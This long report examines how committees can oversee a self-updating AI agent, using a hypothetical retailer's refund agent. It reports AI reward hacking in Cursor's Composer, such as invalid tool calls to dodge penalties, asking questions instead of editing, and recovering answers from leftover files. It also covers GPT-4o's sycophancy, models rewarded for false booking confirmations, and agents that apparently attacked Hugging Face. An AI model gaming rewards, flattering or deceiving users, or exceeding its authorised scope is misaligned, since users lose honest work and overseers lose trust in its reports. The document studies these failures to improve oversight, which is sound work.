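
| Practice | Whom the researchers studied | What a committee has to assume |
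|---|---|---|
| Planted faults with feedback | Individuals searching images | Reading conversations or reports is similar enough to searching images |
| Fewer alerts | Individual clinicians | Members tire of agenda items as clinicians tire of reminders |
| A verdict before seeing the AI's | Individuals | Members will not simply drop their verdicts once colleagues disagree |
| Training about automation bias | Individuals and pairs of students | The benefit extends to larger groups and lasts for months |
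| Different views before discussion | Groups of three | Colleagues will disagree as openly as strangers in a laboratory |

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotating staff, regular practice without AI, and keeping reviewers separate from people who benefit when the agent's work is approved. They suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, but they warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that its measures can become targets. If the retailer rewards supervisors for spending three minutes on each refund, some will keep the refund open for three minutes and then approve it without checking it. All these precautions are sensible, but the paper does not measure how much each one improves the detection of an agent's faults.

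## Records from learning agents in commercial use

Laboratory studies and paid testers can show how a fault arises or why a reviewer misses it, but not how long it lasts in a product that people use. Few companies have published anything about this. Cursor and OpenAI have each described a model that learned something unwanted from its users, and economists have studied German petrol stations where pricing software seems to have raised margins. Cursor's model is most like the retailer's agent because it updates several times a day.

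### A coding model that learns from its users

Cursor sells an editor in which programmers ask an AI agent to write and change code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train Composer, its own model for this work, on users' reactions. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, from sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' reactions into reward signals, and the learning process adjusts the numbers inside the model. Cursor releases the new version if it passes a set of automatic tests without a significant drop in performance. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues do not mention anyone approving versions one by one.

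Cursor also keeps the cycle short so that the model learns from sessions that the same version produced, because training on older sessions makes it more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A retailer that preferred weekly updates could still do this by making one adjustment a week from the current version's conversations, though its agent would learn more slowly.

*How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes CursorBench, one of the tests in Cursor's update gate. Its tasks come from real sessions by Cursor's own engineers, and the company replaces some every few months. They measure the code's correctness and quality, as well as the agent's efficiency and behaviour towards the user. Cursor also compares versions on live traffic, because an answer can satisfy an automatic grader and still feel worse to a programmer. In May 2026 Cursor made the tests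 harder, so earlier and later scores are not comparable. A committee that relied on such tests would have to rerun its fixed baseline each time they changed.

Cursor reports one A/B test of the method, on Composer 1.5. Users kept the agent's edits in their code 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies arrived 10.3% faster. These gains are modest and believable, but the company does not give the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error. The measures also seem close to what the model learns from, which makes them weak evidence about anything else. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead says the live training uses signs that a user was "happy or sad" with the model's work, but he declined to describe the reward signal in more detail when the interviewer asked. Cursor may have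 good commercial reasons for withholding this, but it means outsiders cannot check the reward signal, which a committee should examine first.

### Broken tool calls and convenient questions

Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward for failing a hard task by making an invalid call, and it learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor corrected this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. Orseau and Armstrong had warned in 2016 that deleting interrupted histories would probably bias what an agent learns, and discarding the examples with invalid calls had a similar effect.

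Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The reason is easiest to see in the reward for Tab, Cursor's autocompletion model, which the company had trained on live feedback earlier. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

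0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab therefore does best by making no suggestion when p is below 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. So users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

An autocompletion tool can acceptably suggest nothing, but a programmer who asks an agent to fix a program wants a fix. Composer's actual reward is secret, but if it worked like Tab's, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance would earn −0.05 on average and a clarifying question would earn 0, so the model would ask a question. Jackson and colleagues say that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask rather than edit never reversed, and that the share of replies containing edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had acted. Cursor noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed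 the reward.

Cursor does not say when either fault began, how many versions had it, how long the correction took or who noticed the broken calls. A committee could have seen both faults in two figures that require no understanding of the model: the share of training records that the software discarded, with the reasons, and the share of requests that ended in an edit.

The retailer's equivalent is an unrated conversation. If the share of conversations that end without a rating rises from its usual 60% to 66%, another 1,200 a day are missing from the learning data. The agent may have found a way to end difficult conversations before the customer reaches the rating screen, which would raise its average rating.

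### How far users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that it also makes the hacking easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to finish will object, making each attempt something like a bug report. They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

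That argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, but both of Composer's tricks worked because it did not. The broken calls probably annoyed users, but Cursor's software discarded those sessions before the annoyance could affect the reward. Cursor found the missing edits through its own monitoring.

The argument is much stronger for faults that users notice quickly than for problems that appear months later. Composer's users respond within about an hour of an edit, and a programmer soon discovers that a program won't run. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults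 rose by 30%, the code became 41% more complex, and both increases lasted. Further analysis suggested that these problems then slowed the projects down.

The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, before Composer learned from live use, so the study does not test the learning process. Its comparison is also valid only if adopters would otherwise have developed like the comparison projects, which is doubtful if teams tend to adopt a new tool just as they begin a burst of work. Still, the study gives a plausible example of harm that users accept at the time. When a programmer keeps a needlessly complicated edit, it counts as a success in Cursor's measure, the share of edits kept.

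Users cannot see some faults. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated customers who could not see that the booking tool had failed rewarded false booking confirmations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a gate built from those tests would have let them through. The experiments used a small model. A real traveller would eventually discover the missing booking at the airport, but only after the rating had entered the training data.

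Cursor has since described more elaborate cheating in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The model had to rebuild features that the company had deleted from programs. In one case it recovered part of the answer from a leftover file, and in another it took apart compiled code to reconstruct a missing component. Both happened in simulated training, where no user could have complained, which fits Cursor's claim that cheating is easier to hide there. The company found them with AI monitoring tools, which can inspect steps that a user never sees.

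The retailer has another reason to doubt the argument. Unlike programmers, who suffer when Composer cheats, customers benefit from undeserved refunds, so the people best placed to report the fault have an incentive not to.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Such excessive agreement is called sycophancy.

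OpenAI updated GPT-4o through separate training runs, not continuous learning. It had released five major updates in about a year, and people decided whether to launch each one. A committee could easily have met before every release, so human review failed here under much easier conditions than the retailer's.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

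Before launch, OpenAI put the new version through automatic tests, safety checks, hands-on sessions with experienced staff and a small A/B test. The automatic test results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI launched the model because it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease.

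The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded, from user feedback and its own signals, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In the terms of the delay formula, detection took roughly three days, the decision less than a day and the rollback one day.

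That is fast by most standards, but 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The order of the repairs is also worth copying at the retailer. Its duty officer could keep a short instruction ready, such as "offer no refund unless the customer asks for one", to reduce the damage while engineers restore the baseline.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI researchers were studying related problems. But no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. A committee could have found this gap without predicting the flattery, by listing each written aim beside the test that covered it.

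The testers' unease is harder to interpret. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automatic tests and A/B results over the people who had tried the model. OpenAI largely agreed. But the company does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they felt that way about every release, a rule that let them block one would have stopped the good updates too. A firm can check how often testers' unease is justified by recording each tester's verdict before launch and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

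### Whether the promised changes worked

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence was somebody's judgement. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce smaller updates. It planned an optional early phase in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it. In its first statement, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

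Later reports support part of this. OpenAI published results for sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, so it had kept its promise to measure it. The company said the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke flattery had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. But OpenAI ran that test itself, and a company is most likely to fix a problem that has just embarrassed it. The figures do not show whether the new review would catch a different fault that no test yet covers. Finding out would require a record of launches that someone stopped on judgement alone, and of what they had noticed.

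Independent research suggests that the pressure towards flattery remains. In a 2025 preprint, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted them more. OpenAI saw a similar reaction when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. So many users objected that it restored the older model for paying customers within days, though some may have preferred GPT-4o for its writing. Still, a committee that corrects an agent's flattery should expect complaints and lower ratings, and should agree beforehand not to treat them as proof of a mistake.

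### Margins at German petrol stations

Pricing software offers evidence that doesn't depend on what a company decides to reveal. German petrol stations must report their price changes to a unit of the federal competition authority, and researchers can use the data. Software that sets petrol prices with machine learning became widely available in Germany in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used the price records to study the software's effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024.

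The economists did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from three measures: how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a nearby competitor. They treated a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly at about the same time.

Stations might also have adopted the software because they already expected better margins. To deal with this, the economists predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its whole brand. A decision at a brand's headquarters affects whether a station gets the software but should have little to do with local conditions.

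In the working paper, adoption raised the average margin, the gap between the pump price and the station's costs, by about 9%. The effect depended on the local competition:

| Stations in the local market | Which of them adopted | Effect on margins |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No clear rise |
| Two | One of the two | No clear rise |
| Two | Both | About 28% higher |

If the software had merely become better at estimating what drivers would pay, a station with no nearby competitor should have gained too, so weaker competition explains the pattern better. In the journal version, margins in three-station markets also rose only when all the stations adopted the software.

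Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing software. That delay is consistent with the programs slowly learning not to undercut each other, as other programs had in laboratory experiments, but it does not prove that they did. The economists could not examine the software, and some stations they counted as adopters may have changed their pricing for another reason.

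A committee meeting monthly at one of these companies would have seen no effect for about a year, and then higher profits. To recognise the problem, it would have needed the economists' comparison between places where the company faced a competitor and places where it didn't. If the retailer ever lets its agent set discounts, the committee should ask for the same comparison across products.

### What the law reaches

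American competition law generally forbids agreements to fix prices, but it allows a company to charge more because it expects its competitors to do the same. If two programs learn separately to keep prices high, there may be no agreement to prosecute. Recent cases have therefore focused on software that several competitors share.

The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and would let it train its models on that data only if the data is at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor would check that RealPage complied. The settlement is especially relevant to an oversight committee because it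 restricts what a commercial model may learn from and requires outside checks.

Competitors' use of the same pricing software is not automatically illegal. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas Strip hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs no longer alleged that the hotels had pooled confidential information through it. Some states have since added restrictions. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bars companies from coercing others into following the algorithm's recommended prices. New York has restricted landlords' use of software that coordinates rents.

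These rules would help if the retailer rented a discount tool from a vendor that also served its competitors. The committee should ask the vendor whose data the tool learns from and how old that data is. But if the German stations' software learned from public prices alone to keep prices high, most of these rules would not apply to it. The committee would have to decide for itself whether the firm was willing to profit that way.

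### Faults that leave no record

The three days OpenAI took to detect the flattery is probably a short time to detect a problem, because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT and the flattery was visible in its replies. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI took until 20 July 2026 to find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Evidence that pricing software was costing German drivers money took about three years to emerge.

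Firms also choose what to publish, and they cannot report faults that nobody notices. In an article promoting its training method, Cursor described two faults that it had already corrected. OpenAI wrote about the problem with GPT-4o after users had noticed it. Neither account gives a failure rate, and Cursor does not say how many versions its gate has rejected.

Suppose learning agents develop 100 sudden faults and 100 gradual ones in a year. The firms that own them notice 90 of the sudden faults, after an average of two days, and 10 of the gradual ones, after 60 days. If the firms published everything they knew, 90% of the recorded faults would be sudden and the average detection time would be about eight days. A committee that relied on those records would prepare mainly for sudden faults, while 90 gradual ones continued unnoticed.

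The retailer can measure how long it takes to detect a fault without waiting for a real one. An engineer could copy a month of past records, alter the copy so that refunds rise gradually by 5%, and play it through the monitoring system without telling the duty officer which month is false. The test would involve no customers. If the officer takes 25 days to raise the alarm, the committee knows roughly how long a real fault of that size would go unnoticed.

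## Case histories and surveys of oversight committees

Detecting a fault achieves little if nobody can act on it when the agent's own team wants to continue. OpenAI, Microsoft, Axon and Google have set up committees to review AI or related products, though not for an agent that retrains itself every few hours. The committees differed in their mandates, independence, access to data and power to stop a product. The most useful evidence is what happened when a committee disagreed with management, but for some committees there is no public record of that.

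### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee in May of that year. Its four members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to review his own decisions. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. In September, after a 90-day review, OpenAI reorganised the committee without him. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

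Public descriptions of the committee's power vary slightly. The Decoder reported in 2024 that the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". In a February update on its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as having that authority, without mentioning the rest of the board. The difference would matter if the committee wanted to stop a launch and the other directors did not.

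The committee became more independent in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. A non-profit foundation controls the corporation, and the committee belongs to the foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out a condition that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the corporation's board. The chair can still attend that board's meetings as an observer and receive its information on safety decisions, according to Fortune (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, says the most important condition is that the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests,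 when they decide on safety and security.

However, the foundation holds about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Delaying a product could therefore reduce the value of the foundation's own assets. The article also reports that OpenAI did not answer a journalist's questions about how it would protect the foundation's independence.

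For ordinary decisions under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders then accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often the committee has overruled one of those decisions. When the Associated Press asked Kolter, in the interview that Fortune published, whether his committee had ever halted a release, he declined to say.

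### The committee during the 2026 pauses

OpenAI held back work several times in 2026, and these decisions seem to be the kind the committee exists to oversee. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. By 1 September the company considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

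Neither account mentions the committee, so there is no public record of whether it asked for the pause, approved the restart or heard about either beforehand.

The documented power to pause belongs to staff. When OpenAI's monitoring software detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Their job resembles that of the retailer's duty officer, and no committee could do it that quickly. A committee would have time to decide on a restart after weeks of work, but OpenAI has not said publicly who made that decision in August.

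The committee's role is also unclear in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model that OpenAI decided in September not to release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and not giving up too easily on difficult tasks. The report is good evidence that OpenAI can shelve a product, but it does not mention the committee and so does not show that the committee forced the decision.

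*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, publicly addressed the committee and two other bodies in October, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. It argued that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, and asked OpenAI to set clear rules for such work. OpenAI's research leaders, not the committee, replied that the dismissed researchers had broken policies on sensitive information and that the company had not dismissed them for speaking out, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

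An outsider can't settle who is right, but the dispute matters for any committee that hears mostly from managers, because such a committee depends on employees to tell it what the briefings omit. Outside evaluators may not be able to supply that information. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, took part in a pilot inside OpenAI and said the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

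Paul Christiano, a government adviser on AI who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the committee in September 2026, a few weeks before the dismissals. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". It is hard to judge the committee by that standard while its decisions remain private.

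His other job, advising the government centre that evaluates frontier models, limits his independence in an unusual way. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from everything concerning OpenAI. The government therefore loses his help with part of its testing now that he has brought his expertise to OpenAI's committee.

### A test that bypassed the safety board

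Representatives of Microsoft and OpenAI sat on a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve important releases of OpenAI's models in advance. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that, according to former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Kokotajlo said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to prevent a wider release.

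Microsoft first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that some small tests had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist* reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

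In both episodes, a committee's approval was compulsory on paper. The retailer could avoid a repeat by having its release software refuse any version that lacks a recorded approval or falls outside the permitted range of change. It should apply the same rule to trials, because a trial on 1% of conversations would reach 200 customers a day, though an engineer may not think of it as a release.

### Advisers who could only resign

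Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. In 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. For a while, this was a fairly encouraging example of a company taking unwelcome advice.

In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a narrow trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Board members had pleaded with the company not to make the announcement. Nine of the 12 resigned, and at about the same time Axon paused the project.

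The resignations may have helped to stop the drones, although Axon's announcement of the drones had also provoked a public outcry. Most of the board's experts had now left, so they could no longer examine Axon's next product. The board's earlier success on face recognition didn't last. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

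Google announced the eight members of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. One of the other members withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

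The council's history therefore provides no evidence of how outside advisers handle a difficult product. It failed because Google chose the members without finding out whether its own staff would accept them. Dropping James might have satisfied the petitioners, but it would also have shown the remaining members that public pressure could remove them. A company can reduce this problem by consulting staff and customers before it appoints anyone, and by setting rules for removing members.

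### Committees that monitor clinical trials

Medicine has much longer experience of supervising something while its results are still coming in. A data monitoring committee reviews a clinical trial's results as they accumulate and advises whether to continue. In 1967, an American government report recommended this kind of outside review for large trials, and the FDA issued guidance on it in 2006.

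The members are typically doctors and at least one statistician, with no financial stake in the treatment and no part in running the trial. An independent statistician prepares a report for them. In an open session, the company or agency that sponsors the trial can discuss matters such as recruitment. The sponsor then leaves, and the committee compares results between the treatment groups in private.

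The privacy protects the trial as well as the members. Doctors who knew that a drug was outperforming the placebo after 200 patients might stop enrolling people who could be given the placebo, and a sponsor might change how it measures success. The retailer has a similar reason to withhold interim comparisons between the agent and the frozen baseline from the team that runs the agent, since the team could adjust the agent to suit those comparisons.

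The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how an oversight committee can catch a harmful treatment. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors were prescribing drugs that suppressed them. The trial compared such drugs with a placebo, using only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already reduced. By April 1989, 56 of 730 patients given either of two of these drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on the placebo. The committee recommended stopping that part of the trial.

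All of those patients had improved on the proxy. Their doctors could not have detected the harm from individual cases, because people often die after heart attacks anyway. The committee could detect it because the trial had a comparison group and its members could see the deaths in each group. A retailer that measures only star ratings has no comparison group and no data on harm in each group.

In most trials the sponsor, not the committee, makes the final decision to stop. The committee's influence comes partly from outsiders who will eventually examine the results. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee told the company and a government research institute that the announcement might have relied on outdated information. The institute made the concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca soon published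 an updated figure of 76%. Because the committee could go to the institute, it didn't have to persuade the company first.

| Committee | Mandate | Independence | Access to data | Power to stop | What happened in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety and security across OpenAI | Directors of the controlling foundation; the chair must stay off the company's board | Briefings from managers; the chair may observe the company's board | Can delay a release | No public record |
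| Deployment Safety Board | Important releases of OpenAI's models | Representatives of the two companies | Relied on the companies to submit models | Its approval was compulsory | Microsoft ran tests without approval |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Ethics of policing products | Outside experts chosen by Axon | What Axon showed it | None | Axon announced the drones, and nine members resigned |
| Google's council | Ethical questions about AI | Outside experts chosen by Google | None, since it never met | None | Google dissolved it before any could arise |
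| Typical trial monitoring committee | Patients' safety and the trial's validity | No stake in the result | Full results by treatment group, which the sponsor cannot see | Usually recommends | AstraZeneca's committee alerted a government institute |

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

A committee that keeps checking results will sometimes see a difference that is only due to chance. Researchers commonly call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. Suppose a treatment has no effect and the committee tests it at this threshold five times, after each fifth of the data. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, nearly three times what the committee probably thinks it is accepting. It would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if each test used only new data, but the tests overlap because each includes all the earlier data.

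In 1969, Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated that two looks at the data give an 8% chance of a false alarm, 10 looks give 19% and 20 give 25%. If the looks never end, a false alarm eventually becomes certain.

Statisticians solve this with a group-sequential stopping boundary, a set of stricter thresholds that together keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%. Stuart Pocock's version, published in 1977, uses the same threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one in 1979 that is very strict at first and relaxes as the data accumulates. For five equally spaced looks, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at look k is:

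zₖ = 2.04 × √(5 ÷ k)

Here z is the observed difference divided by the amount that chance would typically produce. The table gives the corresponding significance thresholds.

| Look | Share of the data | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Suppose the retailer keeps 1% of conversations, or 6,000 a month, on the frozen baseline, and about half of conversations end in a refund. After one month, chance typically moves the gap in refund rates between the two versions by about 0.65 percentage points. Under the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the gap needed to stop the learning would be 2.9 points after one month, about one point after three months, and 0.6 points after five.

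An agent that gives unwarranted refunds in an extra 1% of conversations would therefore typically not reach the boundary until the third look. At $5,000 a day, the fault would by then have cost about $450,000. Trial committees face the same difficulty, and often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. The retailer's committee should do the same, especially since it can freeze the learning without taking the agent out of service.

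The looks don't have to follow a fixed timetable. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed how a committee can divide the 5% among its looks according to how much data has arrived. A committee worried about a sudden run of complaints could then hold an extra meeting without invalidating the later ones.

### A treatment that changes between looks

These methods assume that the treatment stays the same. Patients who take a tablet in January and in June get the same drug, so combining their results gives a better estimate of the drug's effect. By June, however, the retailer's January results describe a version of its agent that was replaced long ago.

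Suppose that each month the committee compares how often the agent and the frozen baseline settle complaints correctly. The agent is two percentage points better in the first month, one point better in the second, equal in the third, one point worse in the fourth and two points worse in the fifth. If the committee pools all the data, as in a trial, the average difference after five months is zero, and the members would see no reason to stop an agent that is now clearly worse than the version it replaced.

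The early strictness of the O'Brien–Fleming boundary is also harder to justify at the retailer. Unlike a drug in a trial, the retailer's agent changes while evidence accumulates, so later evidence is about a different agent, which may have become more harmful.

The boundary would still limit false alarms if the committee treated the whole learning process as the treatment and compared customers using the learning agent with those on the frozen version. If learning made no difference, the agent could change any number of times without raising the false alarm rate. But the result would show only whether learning had helped on average, not whether the current version was any good.

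Factories have a more suitable method for noticing a change, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up recent shortfalls and resets to zero when things are going well:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + shortfall − allowance)

The shortfall is how far the agent is behind the baseline that month, and the allowance keeps small differences from accumulating. With an allowance of 0.5 points, the total stays at zero for the first three months, rises to 0.5 in the fourth and reaches 2.0 in the fifth. If the committee had set the alarm at 1.5, it would have sounded in the fifth month, when the pooled average was still zero. In practice the retailer would calculate the total daily and set the alarm level according to how often it could tolerate a false alarm, perhaps once in two years.

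A stricter committee could freeze each version long enough to test it properly. It would know much more about each version, but the agent would learn more slowly. Some newer clinical trials are more like a learning agent because they add and drop treatments as results arrive, but each treatment usually stays the same while patients are taking it.

Another difference is that a trial ends and its results are published, while the retailer's agent has no planned last update. The retailer's committee therefore can't count on a final analysis to reveal a mistake it missed. Trial committees' independence and private access to comparative results would work quite well for the retailer, but their stopping boundaries would work only if the retailer is careful about what it has held constant.

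### How many companies give a board committee this job

Company filings provide the best counts of board committees that oversee AI, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors in a filing, whereas a director can exaggerate in an anonymous survey without that risk. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, examined the 2025 filings of Fortune 100 companies, the largest American companies by revenue. It found that 40% had assigned AI to at least one board committee, up from 11% a year earlier, and that they most often chose the audit committee.

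Part of the increase may be in disclosure, since some boards probably discussed AI in 2024 without mentioning it, then added a sentence when investors began to ask. A sentence about AI in a committee's charter doesn't show that the committee has ever changed anything. EY sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits from interest in the subject, but anyone can check its count against the filings.

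Survey results depend heavily on definitions. ISS-Corporate, which sells governance services to companies, reported in 2025 that about 32% of S&P 500 companies had disclosed board oversight of AI or a director with AI expertise. A board with one expert and no committee would count toward that figure but not EY's. The two percentages also cover different years and companies, so comparing them does not show a trend.

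Surveys find that more boards discuss AI than formally assign responsibility for it to a committee. In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors, which trains board members, 62% said their boards regularly discussed AI, but only 27% had added it to a committee's charter. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed almost 700 directors and executives that year, and 31% said AI was not on their board's agenda. People who care about AI are probably more likely to answer such surveys, so both may overstate how much attention boards give it.

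It is harder to find out how often committees discuss AI. Filings usually give the number of times a committee met but not how long it spent on each subject. Audit committees at S&P 500 companies meet about eight times a year, according to annual counts by Spencer Stuart, a recruitment firm. If the retailer's audit committee met that often and discussed the agent every time, there would be about 219 updates between discussions. The committee would also have to review the company's accounts at those meetings.

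None of these counts or surveys records whether a company's agents update themselves. A company whose chatbot has fixed instructions and one whose agent retrains itself every five hours can both report that "the audit committee oversees AI". It would be more useful to ask whether the committee has approved a range of changes the agent may make, and when it last stopped an update. The counts also predate the White House Accord, whose signatories have promised to aim for a board committee.

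Figures on failed AI projects usually don't measure how often companies withdraw agents already in use. Gartner's 2025 figure is a forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. S&P Global's survey that year found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects before putting them into use, up from 17%.

Figures from software vendors deserve more suspicion, because companies that sell monitoring tools benefit from reporting that many firms have had to withdraw an agent, while companies that sell agents benefit from reporting that few have. The term "rolled back" might cover a dangerous failure, a budget problem or a ten-minute return to the previous version. Even an accurate number would be ambiguous, because a firm with a good committee may reverse more updates than one that never checks. To interpret the rate, a reader would need to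 know how many agents were in use, why each firm acted and how many harmful agents it left running.

### Designing a committee that can disagree

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, divide the problem into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. They list options for each choice without treating one design as right for every company. Judging by the case histories, some of these options look much better than others for the retailer.

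The committee's responsibilities should continue after launch. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes how Sony's ethics committee reviews a proposal and then gives the project team feedback. That suits a product that stays roughly as proposed, but at the retailer the proposal goes out of date within hours. The charter should cover trials, changes of purpose and restarts after a pause. Axon's drones are an example of why changes of purpose matter. The board had considered a narrow police trial, but the company announced a product for schools.

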